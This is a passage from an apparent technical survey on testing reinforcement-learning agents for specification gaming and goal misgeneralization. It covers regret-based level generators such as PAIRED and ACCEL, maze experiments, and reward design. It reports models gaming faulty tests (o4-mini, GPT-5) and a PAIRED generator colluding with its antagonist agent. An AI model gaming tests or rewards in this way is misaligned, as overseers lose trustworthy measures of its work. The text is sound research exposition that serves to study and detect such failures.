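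The assumption is less safe for specification gaming. In the merging example from Pan and colleagues, a predictor trained on the small networks would have had no examples of the blocked ramp. Coding agents sometimes show the opposite pattern. *SpecBench* (2026) finds that stronger models have a smaller gap between their scores on visible and held-out tests, although even the strongest still have one. Gabor and colleagues found no consistent trend. Gaming declined among Anthropic's reasoning models, but o4-mini and GPT-5 gamed faulty tests at a higher rate. A tester therefore cannot count on weaker models to reveal how a stronger one will game its reward.

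### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers use a similar search, *adaptive stress testing*, on aircraft and cars. The search can control how a run starts and what happens during it, such as sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. It maximises likelihood because almost any system will fail under sufficiently unlucky conditions. For example, an oncoming car could always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, but an engineer would learn little about the system under test from that crash.

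They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, using reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances. A near mid-air collision counted as a failure. A second version of the search ran two simulators in parallel and looked for cases where ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. Engineers can use this comparison to check whether an update has introduced a new weakness.

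*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and, by using deep reinforcement learning instead of tree search, found failures that were more likely to occur. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) removed the need to run a separate search for each starting condition. But a crash label does not indicate whether the car could have avoided the crash. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that the search tended to find unavoidable crashes and to repeat the same types. They had to add knowledge about driving to the search to find a more useful and varied set of crashes.

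### The need for a failure label

All these methods need someone to define failure before the search begins. In both domains used by Uesato and colleagues, the reward already included a large penalty for the failure. Their experiments therefore found starting conditions where an agent performed badly on a reasonable reward, and did not test whether the reward was wrong.

Alice could use such a search to find dangerous maps quickly, but only if she labelled entering lava as a failure, which would require her to already know what her reward had left out. The search finds only violations of written rules, so it would miss edge cases that nobody had written a rule for.

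Newer methods for language models have the same limit. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model produces a specified kind of output from a fixed prompt. They alter a copy of the model's weights to make the event more common, sample from the copy, and use importance sampling to estimate the original model's rate. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Their most easily verified setting tests whether certain tokens appear in the output. For the rarest events in that setting, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, after accounting for the training of the copy.

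Unlike some earlier approaches, the method can start without any examples of the event. It requires a yes-or-no test that detects the event and a smoother score to guide the changes to the weights. To estimate how often a model games a grader, a developer would therefore have to supply a test that distinguishes gaming from honest work.

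## Level generators that maximise regret

The failure searches of Uesato and colleagues and their successors need a person to define failure beforehand. A search based on regret needs no such definition, because it looks for levels where the agent earns much less than the best possible policy would, whatever the agent did wrong.

Researchers developed this kind of search mainly to train agents. In *unsupervised environment design* (UED), an automatic generator chooses an agent's training levels according to how well the agent is doing. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea and an algorithm called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They also hoped such generators would detect troublesome cases before an agent met them in deployment.

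The developer supplies an environment with free parameters, written θ, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. The generator chooses the values of these parameters, and the reward function stays the same in every level.

### Why a hostile generator builds impossible levels

The simplest generator draws levels at random, a method called *domain randomisation*. Randomly scattered blocks rarely form anything like a maze, so the agent gets little practice at navigating mazes.

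A more aggressive generator earns reward when the agent's return falls. The most reliable way to lower the return is to wall off the goal, but an agent learns nothing from training in unsolvable mazes. Dennis and colleagues saw the same problem in a simulated one-legged hopper, where the generator applied forces to the joints. Once those forces reached full strength, the hopper's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

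Regret avoids this by comparing the agent with what is possible in the level. If U_θ(π) is the expected return of policy π in level θ, and π*_θ is the best policy for that level, then

Regret_θ(π) = U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π).

The table gives invented returns for four mazes. Reaching the goal quickly earns close to 1, reaching it slowly earns less, and never reaching it earns 0.

| Level | Agent's return | Best possible return | Generator's reward for lowering the return | Regret |
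|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Long maze | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Walled-off goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator rewarded for lowering the agent's return does best with the walled-off goal, while one rewarded for regret does best with the short maze. The agent does even worse in the long maze, but the best policy also earns less there because the route is longer. When the reward includes a bonus for speed, regret therefore tends to be highest on the easiest level that the agent cannot yet handle. As the agent masters easy levels, their regret disappears and the generator has to build harder ones.

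### One round of PAIRED

Nobody knows the best possible return in a complicated level, so PAIRED estimates it with a second learning agent. The agent that the developer wants to train is the *protagonist*, and the second agent is the *antagonist*. One training round, again with invented returns, goes as follows:

1. The generator builds a maze one object at a time. It places the starting point, then the goal, then the blocks.
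2. Both agents attempt the maze several times. Over four runs the antagonist earns 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the protagonist earns 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.7.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return, which is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.
4. The generator and the antagonist each receive a reward of 0.5, and the protagonist receives −0.5. All three then update their policies.

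If the generator had walled off the goal, both agents would have scored 0 and the generator would have received no reward. As the protagonist gets better at this maze in later rounds, the regret shrinks and the generator gets more reward by building a different one. But the regret estimate depends on the antagonist, so a maze that neither agent can solve has an estimated regret of zero even when a solution exists.

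Dennis and colleagues prove a guarantee that applies if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the generator and the antagonist also respond to the protagonist as well as they jointly can, the protagonist's worst-case regret is as small as any policy could make it. This is the *minimax regret* rule that Savage proposed in decision theory. When every success earns more than every failure, by a gap wider than the differences among successes or among failures, the minimax regret policy succeeds in every level where success is possible, provided some policy can do so. But nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium.

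The researchers then tested the trained agents in human-designed mazes that the agents had never seen. PAIRED's agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts. Agents trained against the return-minimising generator solved it in 10%, and agents trained on random levels never did.

### Replaying and editing levels

A generator like PAIRED's is hard to train because it may place dozens of blocks before it receives a single reward for the whole maze, which doesn't show which blocks mattered. *Prioritized level replay* (PLR) needs no trained generator. It draws random levels, scores the agent's regret in each, stores the highest-scoring levels and trains the agent on them again. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis et al., 2021) showed that PLR is also a form of UED and extended PAIRED's guarantee to a version called robust PLR. In this version, the agent trains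 only on stored levels, and random levels are used only to find new ones to store. The agent trains on less data than in the original PLR but generalises better.

In mazes, both versions of PLR overtook PAIRED well before 250 million training steps, although PAIRED had trained for 3 billion. Generating levels at random and replaying those with high estimated regret worked better than training a generator to build levels, at least in small mazes.

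PLR has no antagonist, so it estimates regret from the agent's own history. One estimate, *maximum Monte Carlo*, averages R_max − V(s_t) over the steps of a run, where R_max is the highest return the agent has ever earned in the level and V(s_t) is the return it currently predicts from the state at step t. Another, *positive value loss*, averages the amounts by which the agent's results exceeded its predictions, counting shortfalls as zero.

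PAIRED's estimate can also be gamed, because the gap between two learning agents is only a proxy for regret. The generator gets more reward when the antagonist succeeds, so it has an incentive to help the antagonist instead of testing both agents fairly. In a car-racing game, Jiang and colleagues found that the generator produced increasingly simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on simple tracks. Dharna and colleagues include PAIRED in their collection of unexpected behaviour as a case of agents that learned to collude.

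*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds level editing to replay. ACCEL takes a level on which the agent has just trained and makes a few random changes, such as adding or removing blocks. It then runs the agent on the edited level without training it, and stores the level if the estimated regret is high. Starting from empty rooms, this process built up complex mazes. It works if small changes to a level usually cause small changes in regret, so that slightly edited versions of a difficult level tend to be difficult too.

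The researchers tested the agents on mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than any in training. ACCEL's agents solved 53% of the mazes and PLR's solved 25%, while agents from all the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the wall on their left.

ACCEL took the idea of evolving levels from POET, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a two-legged walker. POET evolves terrains alongside a population of walkers, each of which specialises in its own terrain. It uses return to measure difficulty, and its designers had to set the limits by hand, discarding terrains where the walker's return fell outside the range from 50 to 300. ACCEL replaces that rule with regret, which is low both for levels that are too easy and for levels that are impossible. It trains a single general agent and reached terrains of comparable difficulty with less than 0.5% of POET's simulation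 steps. Parker-Holder and colleagues note that POET's specialists may still solve terrains that ACCEL's generalist cannot.

### High regret that no agent can reduce

A level can have high regret even if the agent could not have done better with the information it had. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent cannot see which maze it is in. The correct turn gives a reward of 1 and the wrong turn gives −1. An agent that chooses at random has an expected return of 0, while the best policy for each maze earns 1, so the regret is 1 in both. No policy can lower the regret in one maze without raising it in the other.

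Suppose the generator can also offer ordinary mazes, where the agent earns at most 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. Regret in these mazes can never exceed 0.9, so the generator keeps choosing the T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

The ReMiDi method first trains the agent on the levels with the highest regret. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in the situations it met there, excludes levels that the agent cannot tell apart from those, and repeats the search on the remaining levels. In one experiment, the agent had to choose the correct lever out of 64. Some levels showed which lever was correct, while others hid it and offered ten times the reward. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on the hidden version, even though the researchers gave it exact regret values, and its agent then failed when the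 answer was visible. ReMiDi's agent chose correctly every time the answer was visible and guessed as well as possible when it was hidden.

Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to produce stagnation, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. In many of those, one policy can do well in every level. Imperfect estimates of regret also make the generator less likely to settle on a few levels where the agent cannot improve. But the problem matters for anyone who uses regret to search for failures, because the highest-regret levels could mostly be ones where the agent did the best it could. Corso and colleagues had a similar problem with stress tests that kept finding unavoidable crashes.

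### The methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent work casts doubt on the regret estimates. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) collected 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task, ranging from ones the agent never solved to ones it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo was slightly higher in levels that the agent solved more often, although a search for weaknesses needs the opposite. Positive value loss was so noisy that it also prioritised many solved levels. Exact regret worked well in the settings where the researchers could compute it, so the problem was with the estimates rather than the theory.

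Rutherford and colleagues replaced regret with *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in the level. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Their method draws random levels, runs the agent in each, and trains on those with the highest learnability. It beat PLR and ACCEL in four environments. They also proposed a tougher test than a few hand-designed mazes. They sampled 10,000 random but solvable levels, then reran the agent on the small percentage where it did worst to get an unbiased success rate.

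Learnability works less well as a guide when useful levels are rare. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) added a key and a locked door to the usual mazes. The agent can ignore both in most random mazes and needs to fetch the key in only a few. Training on learnable levels did poorly on these mazes, as did PLR with either of the older regret estimates. The researchers introduced an estimate that compares what the agent achieved with the best outcome its own predictions had indicated along the way. They also built a generator that constructs the maze as the agent explores it, and so receives feedback on each part. As the mazes grew from 13 by 13 cells to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, this generator came to outperform the replay methods by a wide margin, although training took about four times as long. Mead and colleagues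 still describe the field's environments as "toy small-scale environments".

The ranking of the methods also varies by environment. Replay had beaten PAIRED in mazes, but *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) reports higher average scores for both PAIRED and ACCEL than for robust PLR with simulated four-legged robots.

These scores are designed for training and may be poorly suited to testing. An agent that fails a solvable level every time has p = 0, so its learnability there is zero. Mead and colleagues likewise set their estimate to zero in any level that the agent has never solved, because they cannot tell whether it is solvable. This makes sense for training, since an agent learns little from a level it never solves. But a tester would want to see those levels, because an agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal would fail many solvable levels every time.

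Other researchers now use language models as generators. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies that act in them, as opponents in a zero-sum game. *SPADE* (2026) generates executable environments and uses hints to estimate regret, while *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes related systems that also generate the reward. One pairs each new task with a program that checks the result, and another, ZeroGUI, has a model estimate the reward from screenshots. The reward in the maze experiments was simple and the researchers had little reason to doubt it, but a system that creates a new reward for every task has many more opportunities to get one wrong.

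### Regret under the wrong reward

PAIRED and its successors calculate regret with the environment's own reward function. They assume this function is correct, and their guarantees define success by it. If the function is the candidate objective, regret measures only how far the agent is from maximising it.

Regret cannot reveal perfect gaming. If a policy earns the highest possible return under the written reward in every level, both terms in the formula are equal and the regret is always zero, however much harm the policy does. Every level then gets the same score, so the generator cannot use regret to find the levels where the policy does harm.

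Alice's lava map, where her reward leaves out the 100-point penalty for lava, shows how large the hidden regret can be.

| | Written reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the lava route | 6 | −94 |
| Return of the detour | 2 | 2 |
| Best available return | 6 | 2 |
| Regret of the lava route | 6 − 6 = 0 | 2 − (−94) = 96 |
| Regret of the detour | 6 − 2 = 4 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

If the robot takes the lava route, a regret-maximising generator with Alice's reward earns nothing by proposing this map.

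Training with such a generator could even make the robot worse. Suppose the protagonist still takes the detour, as Alice would want, but the antagonist has discovered the lava route. The estimated regret is 4, so the generator earns reward for proposing maps like this one, and it can keep doing so until the protagonist drives through the lava too. By then the regret under the written reward has fallen from 4 to 0, while the regret under the intended reward has risen from 0 to 96.

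A more accurate regret estimate would not help, because the error lies in the reward. For tasks that give reward throughout a run, Jiang and colleagues compute maximum Monte Carlo by subtracting the return the agent predicts at the start from the highest return it has earned. For a robot that has mastered the lava route, the estimate is 6 − 6 = 0. Learnability is also zero, because the robot reaches the target every time.

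The search might still draw attention to the lava map during training. While only the antagonist knows the shortcut, the map has positive regret, and anyone who watched both agents there would see one in the lava. But the score alone would not distinguish this map from one where the protagonist had taken a needlessly long route. Once both agents use the shortcut, the regret disappears. A developer who runs the search only on a finished, highly capable agent would therefore miss a flaw that was visible earlier.

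On its own, a regret-maximising generator can expose behaviour that scores badly on the reward as written, including failures of competence and goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent, for example, had high regret because it gave up 10 points by running past the coin. An agent that games its reward imperfectly may also have some regret, but this regret measures how much more reward the agent could have gained from the flaw.

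To find specification gaming, the search needs information about the intended objective that the written reward leaves out. Alice does not have to think of a lava penalty herself if the search considers several rewards she might have meant. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this approach to infer a reward from demonstrations. Its method keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and selects the environment where the current reward estimate performs worst on average over that distribution. An expert then demonstrates the task in that environment.

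In Alice's case, suppose the search assigns a 10% probability to a reward that subtracts 100 points for lava and 90% to the reward she wrote. The expected regret of the robot that drives through lava is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 96 = 9.6. On a map without lava it is zero, so maximising expected regret favours the lava map, even though nobody has specified that lava is bad. If Alice then demonstrates the detour, her original reward, which has no lava penalty, becomes much less likely.

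This still requires that at least one reward in the distribution depend on lava and that the free parameters include lava. Jiang and colleagues warn that the choice of parameters could be a point of failure. A developer can get that choice wrong just as Alice got her reward wrong.

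## Regret search against wrongly learned goals in maze experiments

An agent that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward scores badly in levels where the wrong goal and the intended goal require different behaviour. A search for high regret should therefore find those levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in mazes. The level generators had no information about which wrong goal the mouse might learn.

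### Goals that coincide in training

The experiments use new versions of three mazes that Langosco and colleagues built alongside CoinRun. In one of the original mazes, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but the agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

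In another maze, the target during training was always a yellow diagonal line, so the agent could have learned to seek either the colour or the shape. When the researchers then offered a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

The last maze contained keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while collecting a key earned nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key to earn the most reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

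Langosco and colleagues designed each of these tests around a proxy they expected the agent to learn. A search that works without such a guess would be more useful, because a developer usually doesn't know which unintended goal the agent has learned.

### Distinguishing levels and two theorems

Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by how much return on the true goal an agent could lose by pursuing the proxy. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the maximum return on the true goal. If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so training in that level never penalises a mouse for heading to the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse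 can go to the corner, stay there and get no reward under the true goal.

The danger arises when C-distinguishing levels are more common in deployment than in training. Let α be their share in training and β their share in deployment, with α smaller than β. The worrying case is α near 0 and β near 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return over a fixed mix of training levels. No real training run reaches the exact maximum, so the researchers assume that it may end at any policy within a tolerance ε of the best average. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Their theorem on ordinary training states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy that

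- is within ε of the best average return in training,
- is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and
- falls short of the best true return in deployment by more than βC.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. This policy loses no return in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1, the full range of returns, in distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, suppose the tolerance is 0.01, C is 0.8, and 0.5% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing.

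| | Share of distinguishing levels | Loss in each | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.5% | at most 1 | at most 0.005 |
| Deployment | 90% | more than 0.8 | more than 0.72 |

This policy's training shortfall is within the tolerance, so ordinary training can stop at it, even though the policy loses most of the available return in deployment.

The other theorem concerns policies that satisfy the minimax criterion, meaning that they approximately minimise their worst-case regret when a generator may choose any mix of levels. The policy can observe the whole maze, so in principle a single policy could behave optimally in every level and have zero regret. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most 0.01 under any mix, including the deployment mix. The policy that pursues the proxy does not meet the criterion, because its regret would rise above 0.8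 if the generator offered only distinguishing levels. The researchers also prove the converse, that any policy whose regret stays within the tolerance under every mix satisfies the criterion.

The theorem on ordinary training shows only that a bad policy can pass. A mouse that goes to the cheese also passes, and the theorem does not predict which of the two policies training will produce. The minimax guarantee depends on the generator. If the levels it finds can fall short of the highest regret by up to η, the bound rises to 0.01 + η. A generator that overlooks the distinguishing levels could fall short by 0.8 or more, which would raise the bound to at least 0.81 and leave very little guaranteed.

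The bound also weakens if the agent cannot see everything that matters about the level. In Beukman and colleagues' T-mazes, the agent cannot tell which side the goal is on, so no policy can bring its worst-case regret below 1. If the generator can choose those mazes but the agent is deployed only in ordinary mazes that a single policy could solve perfectly, the bound becomes 0.01 + 1, which is more than the agent could lose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like Beukman and colleagues' would solve this problem.

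Both theorems measure failure by how far the agent's return falls below the best possible return. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* argues that this kind of measure cannot separate a disappointing outcome from a harmful one, and proposes comparing the result with what would have happened without the agent. By that standard, the mouse in the corner does no harm, since it earns 0 and the return would also be 0 without it. The agent that followed the "anti-expert" in Shah and colleagues' experiment did cause harm, because it did worse than if it had done nothing.

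### Mazes, methods and regret estimates

Each maze is a 13-by-13 grid. Every cell has a 25% chance of being a wall, and a run lasts at most 128 steps.

| Environment | Reward | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 for the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a dish | 1 for the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
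| Keys and chests | 1 for each chest | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The classification is approximate. When the cheese can be anywhere, for example, it occasionally lands in the corner or behind walls.

In the dish environment, the run ends when the mouse reaches either object, so a mouse that goes to the dish first loses the cheese. The researchers made the dish easier to learn by recording its position in six layers of the agent's observation and the cheese's position in only one. When they recorded the dish in one layer too, all the methods resisted the wrong goal to some extent, even with few levels that distinguished the two goals. Much of the failure in this environment therefore comes from how the researchers encoded the dish.

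In keys and chests, collecting surplus keys lowers the mouse's return only slightly unless the mouse runs out of time. Each step multiplies the value of a reward by 0.999, so a chest opened on the final step is still worth 0.88.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and added runs at 0% and 100%. They trained each agent for 200 million steps, or 400 million in keys and chests, and tested it on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. They compared three training methods. Domain randomisation trains on random levels from the fixed mix, robust PLR replays those with high regret, and ACCEL also edits them.

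In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could change walls and move the mouse's starting point, but could not alter the cheese, the dish or the number of keys and chests. So ACCEL could make many variants of a distinguishing level it already had, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Robust PLR and ACCEL need an estimate of regret, and the researchers tried two. *Max-latest* is similar to maximum Monte Carlo and subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return so far. *Oracle-latest* replaces the highest return so far with the highest return possible, which a program calculates exactly. For a piece of cheese, the program only has to find the shortest path, but for keys and chests it checks 21,600 possible orders of collection. Such a program exists only because the mazes are simple. The researchers included oracle-latest to simulate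 a better estimator than anyone has for complicated tasks.

### How many distinguishing levels each method needed

Agents trained on random levels learned the wrong goal in cheese in the corner and in keys and chests until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In cheese on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a safe rule for other environments.

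These agents did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels their score on the proxy goal rose as their true return fell, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. In keys and chests, the proxy is hard to write as a reward, so the researchers instead counted the keys the mouse was carrying.

The regret-based methods mostly needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In cheese in the corner, all of them learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret learned the right goal in all three environments at every nonzero share tested. Robust PLR with estimated regret was generally the least reliable of the regret-based methods.

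At the smallest share, 0.001%, only about 16 of the roughly 1.6 million random levels used in a 200-million-step run would be distinguishing, given the researchers' settings. Domain randomisation trains on each of them once, while ACCEL can keep the ones it finds, train on them repeatedly and fill its store with edited copies. The researchers' records fit this explanation, as the generators chose distinguishing levels more often than the underlying mix supplied them, except with estimated regret in keys and chests.

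Longer training on random levels did not close the gap. The researchers extended domain randomisation in the dish environment to 1.5 billion steps. At a share of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped going for the dish, but at lower shares they still did worse than most regret-based agents did after 200 million steps. The regret-based methods took about twice as long for the same amount of training because they also run the agent in levels used only for scoring.

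A generator that minimises the agent's return failed completely, probably because it favoured mazes where the agent never got any reward. For most training mixes in the corner environment, about 80% of the levels in this generator's store were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of random ordinary levels. The agents learned so little that they performed badly even in ordinary levels.

Agents that do well on average can still fail in particular mazes. In one maze layout, the researchers tested agents with the cheese in each of 122 positions. The better methods succeeded in more positions, but some agents still missed the cheese in certain ones. No current method guarantees the low worst-case regret that the theorem assumes.

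### When estimated regret misleads the search

In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. The estimate relies on the agent having done well in the level at least once. In a maze with one piece of cheese, a single lucky run reveals the full return. A high return in keys and chests takes a longer sequence of correct moves, and with only 3 chests in the maze the mouse is unlikely to open them all by chance. An example with invented returns shows the effect:

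| Level | Best possible | Best so far | Current average | Exact regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Exact regret is higher in the level with surplus keys, where the mouse has the wrong priorities, but estimated regret is higher in the ordinary level, because the mouse has done well there at least once. A generator that uses the estimate will keep choosing ordinary levels, giving the mouse less practice with surplus keys than random levels would.

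Mead and colleagues note that estimates of this kind need enough attempts at a level for the best result to approach the true maximum. ACCEL, the more flexible method, may have suffered more than robust PLR because it keeps creating new levels, each with no record of past attempts. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the general problem, in which a generator with poor estimates may favour levels where the agent does badly by chance and overlook levels that would teach it something.

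The error is a particular problem when searching for wrong goals. The more consistently an agent pursues the wrong goal, the less often it reaches the right result by accident, and the closer the estimate gets to zero. A tester who relies on an agent's own record could therefore miss its most consistent failures.

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using either a second agent that estimates the best possible return, as in PAIRED, or the predictions of a value network, which is trained to forecast the return from each state. An experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests caution about value networks. In CoinRun, the network predicted a high return near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end, it kept going right every time it got there, in 114 runs, although the predicted return was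 highest just before the wall. The network had learned a wrong goal, different from the agent's. An estimate of regret based on such predictions could therefore contain the kind of mistake that the search is meant to find.

### Starting with no distinguishing levels

Neither robust PLR nor the main version of ACCEL can find a distinguishing level if the training mix contains none. In another experiment, the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese to a random cell or switch between scarce keys and scarce chests. With these edits, ACCEL kept the agent from learning the wrong goal even when the search started from ordinary levels alone. This worked with both regret estimates, including the one that had failed in keys and chests.

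This is the closest the experiments come to discovering a failure that the training levels did not contain, but the edits made distinguishing levels easy to find, so the generator did not have to search a large space for rare ones. Moving the cheese to a random cell usually produces a distinguishing level. In keys and chests, the edit chose between the two level types with equal probability, so about half of the edited levels had surplus keys. When the researchers limited these edits to produce distinguishing levels only as often as the training mix did, ACCEL did worse than with edits that kept the original level's type.

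The result shows that a developer does not need to know the proxy in advance, as long as the generator can vary the feature that the proxy depends on. For example, a developer could vary the position of every object without suspecting that the mouse had learned to go to the corner. This is easier in a maze than in a richer environment because a maze has fewer features to vary.

### Work since the maze experiments

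No independent replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, and the evidence for regret-based training against wrong goals still comes mainly from these small grids. Later work has taken other approaches to the problem.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Some agents trained on one target, and others trained on a second target afterwards. To study which goals the agents had learned, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for all 276 possible pairs. They then gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

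Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, whereas the agent of Langosco and colleagues had preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so it is hard to guess from one experiment which proxy another agent will learn. Goals from the first stage of training tended to persist after the second, even when the new target did not share the relevant feature. If this holds more widely, developers who discover distinguishing levels late in training may need more of them to correct the agent than they would have at the start. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, which could help a tester decide where to look.

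They could test every pair of objects without a search because the objects differed only in colour and shape. They also did not need a reward for the test mazes, since they only recorded what each agent chose. But those records do not show which choice the designer would have wanted.

Another approach is to read the policy itself. In a small grid where the target and the lava never moved, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent whose policy is a decision tree that a person can read. The tree showed that the agent had learned to solve only that exact layout, not to reach the target in general. Tests confirmed this: the agent got stuck when the target or the lava was moved. An agent that gets stuck may have lost its competence rather than acquired a different goal, so this is a weaker example of goal misgeneralization than the mouse that walks efficiently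 to an empty corner.

### The reward in the rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in just these unusual cases. The assumption holds in their mazes because the program gives the reward when the mouse and the cheese share a cell, wherever that cell is.

Regret search would fail if the designer had made the same mistake as the mouse and rewarded reaching the corner. The mouse would then have zero regret, like Alice's robot in the lava, and the minimax theorem would guarantee a mouse that goes to the corner wherever the cheese is.

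The yellow line shows a less obvious version of the problem. In training, "reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" describe the same reward. When a level contains a yellow gem and a red line, the training levels don't determine which one should earn the reward, so the designer has to decide, and regret depends on that decision. If the designer rewards reaching the line, an agent that chose the gem has high regret and the search will find it. If the designer rewards reaching anything yellow, perhaps because that rule was easier to program, the same behaviour has no regret.

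A learned reward model is riskier still, because it has to extrapolate from human-labelled examples. If those examples came from ordinary levels, the model could learn the same proxy as the agent, and would then reward the agent for following it in levels where the proxy differs from the intended goal.

The experiments therefore support regret search in a fairly specific case, where a developer trusts the reward in every situation but cannot train or test the agent in all of them. This may be realistic when a simple rule defines success and the difficulty lies in the variety of situations, but it is less realistic when the designer considered only common situations when writing the reward. For that second case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels instead of trusting the written reward.

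## Driving scenarios proposed to the reward designer

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) had already treated the true goal as uncertain in experiments with a simulated car. Its program looks for traffic scenes in which the designer's reward may not reflect what she wants, and shows them to her so that she can revise the reward. She does not have to define failure beforehand, because her judgement of each scene serves as the independent check.

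### A written reward as evidence

The method builds on *inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced along with the lava map. Designers usually test a reward in a few environments and adjust it until the robot behaves well there. The finished reward is good evidence of what they want in those environments but weak evidence of what they want elsewhere. On Alice's maps of dirt and grass, a reward with a lava penalty would have produced the same routes as the one she wrote, so her choice is no reason to think she wants the robot to ignore lava.

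To make this precise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the designer as someone who usually, but not always, writes a reward that works where she tests it. Let w* be the intended reward, w̃ the reward she writes, and M₁ to Mₙ the environments she tests it in. In He and Dragan's version, the probability that she writes w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*, M₁…Mₙ) ∝ exp(β · Σᵢ R_w*(ξ(w̃, Mᵢ))).

Here ξ(w̃, Mᵢ) is the trajectory that earns the most under the written reward in environment Mᵢ, and R_w* is that trajectory's return under the intended reward. A designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in her test environments scores well under the intended reward. Her reliability is measured by β. If β is 0, she is equally likely to write any reward, and if β is large, she almost always writes one of the best.

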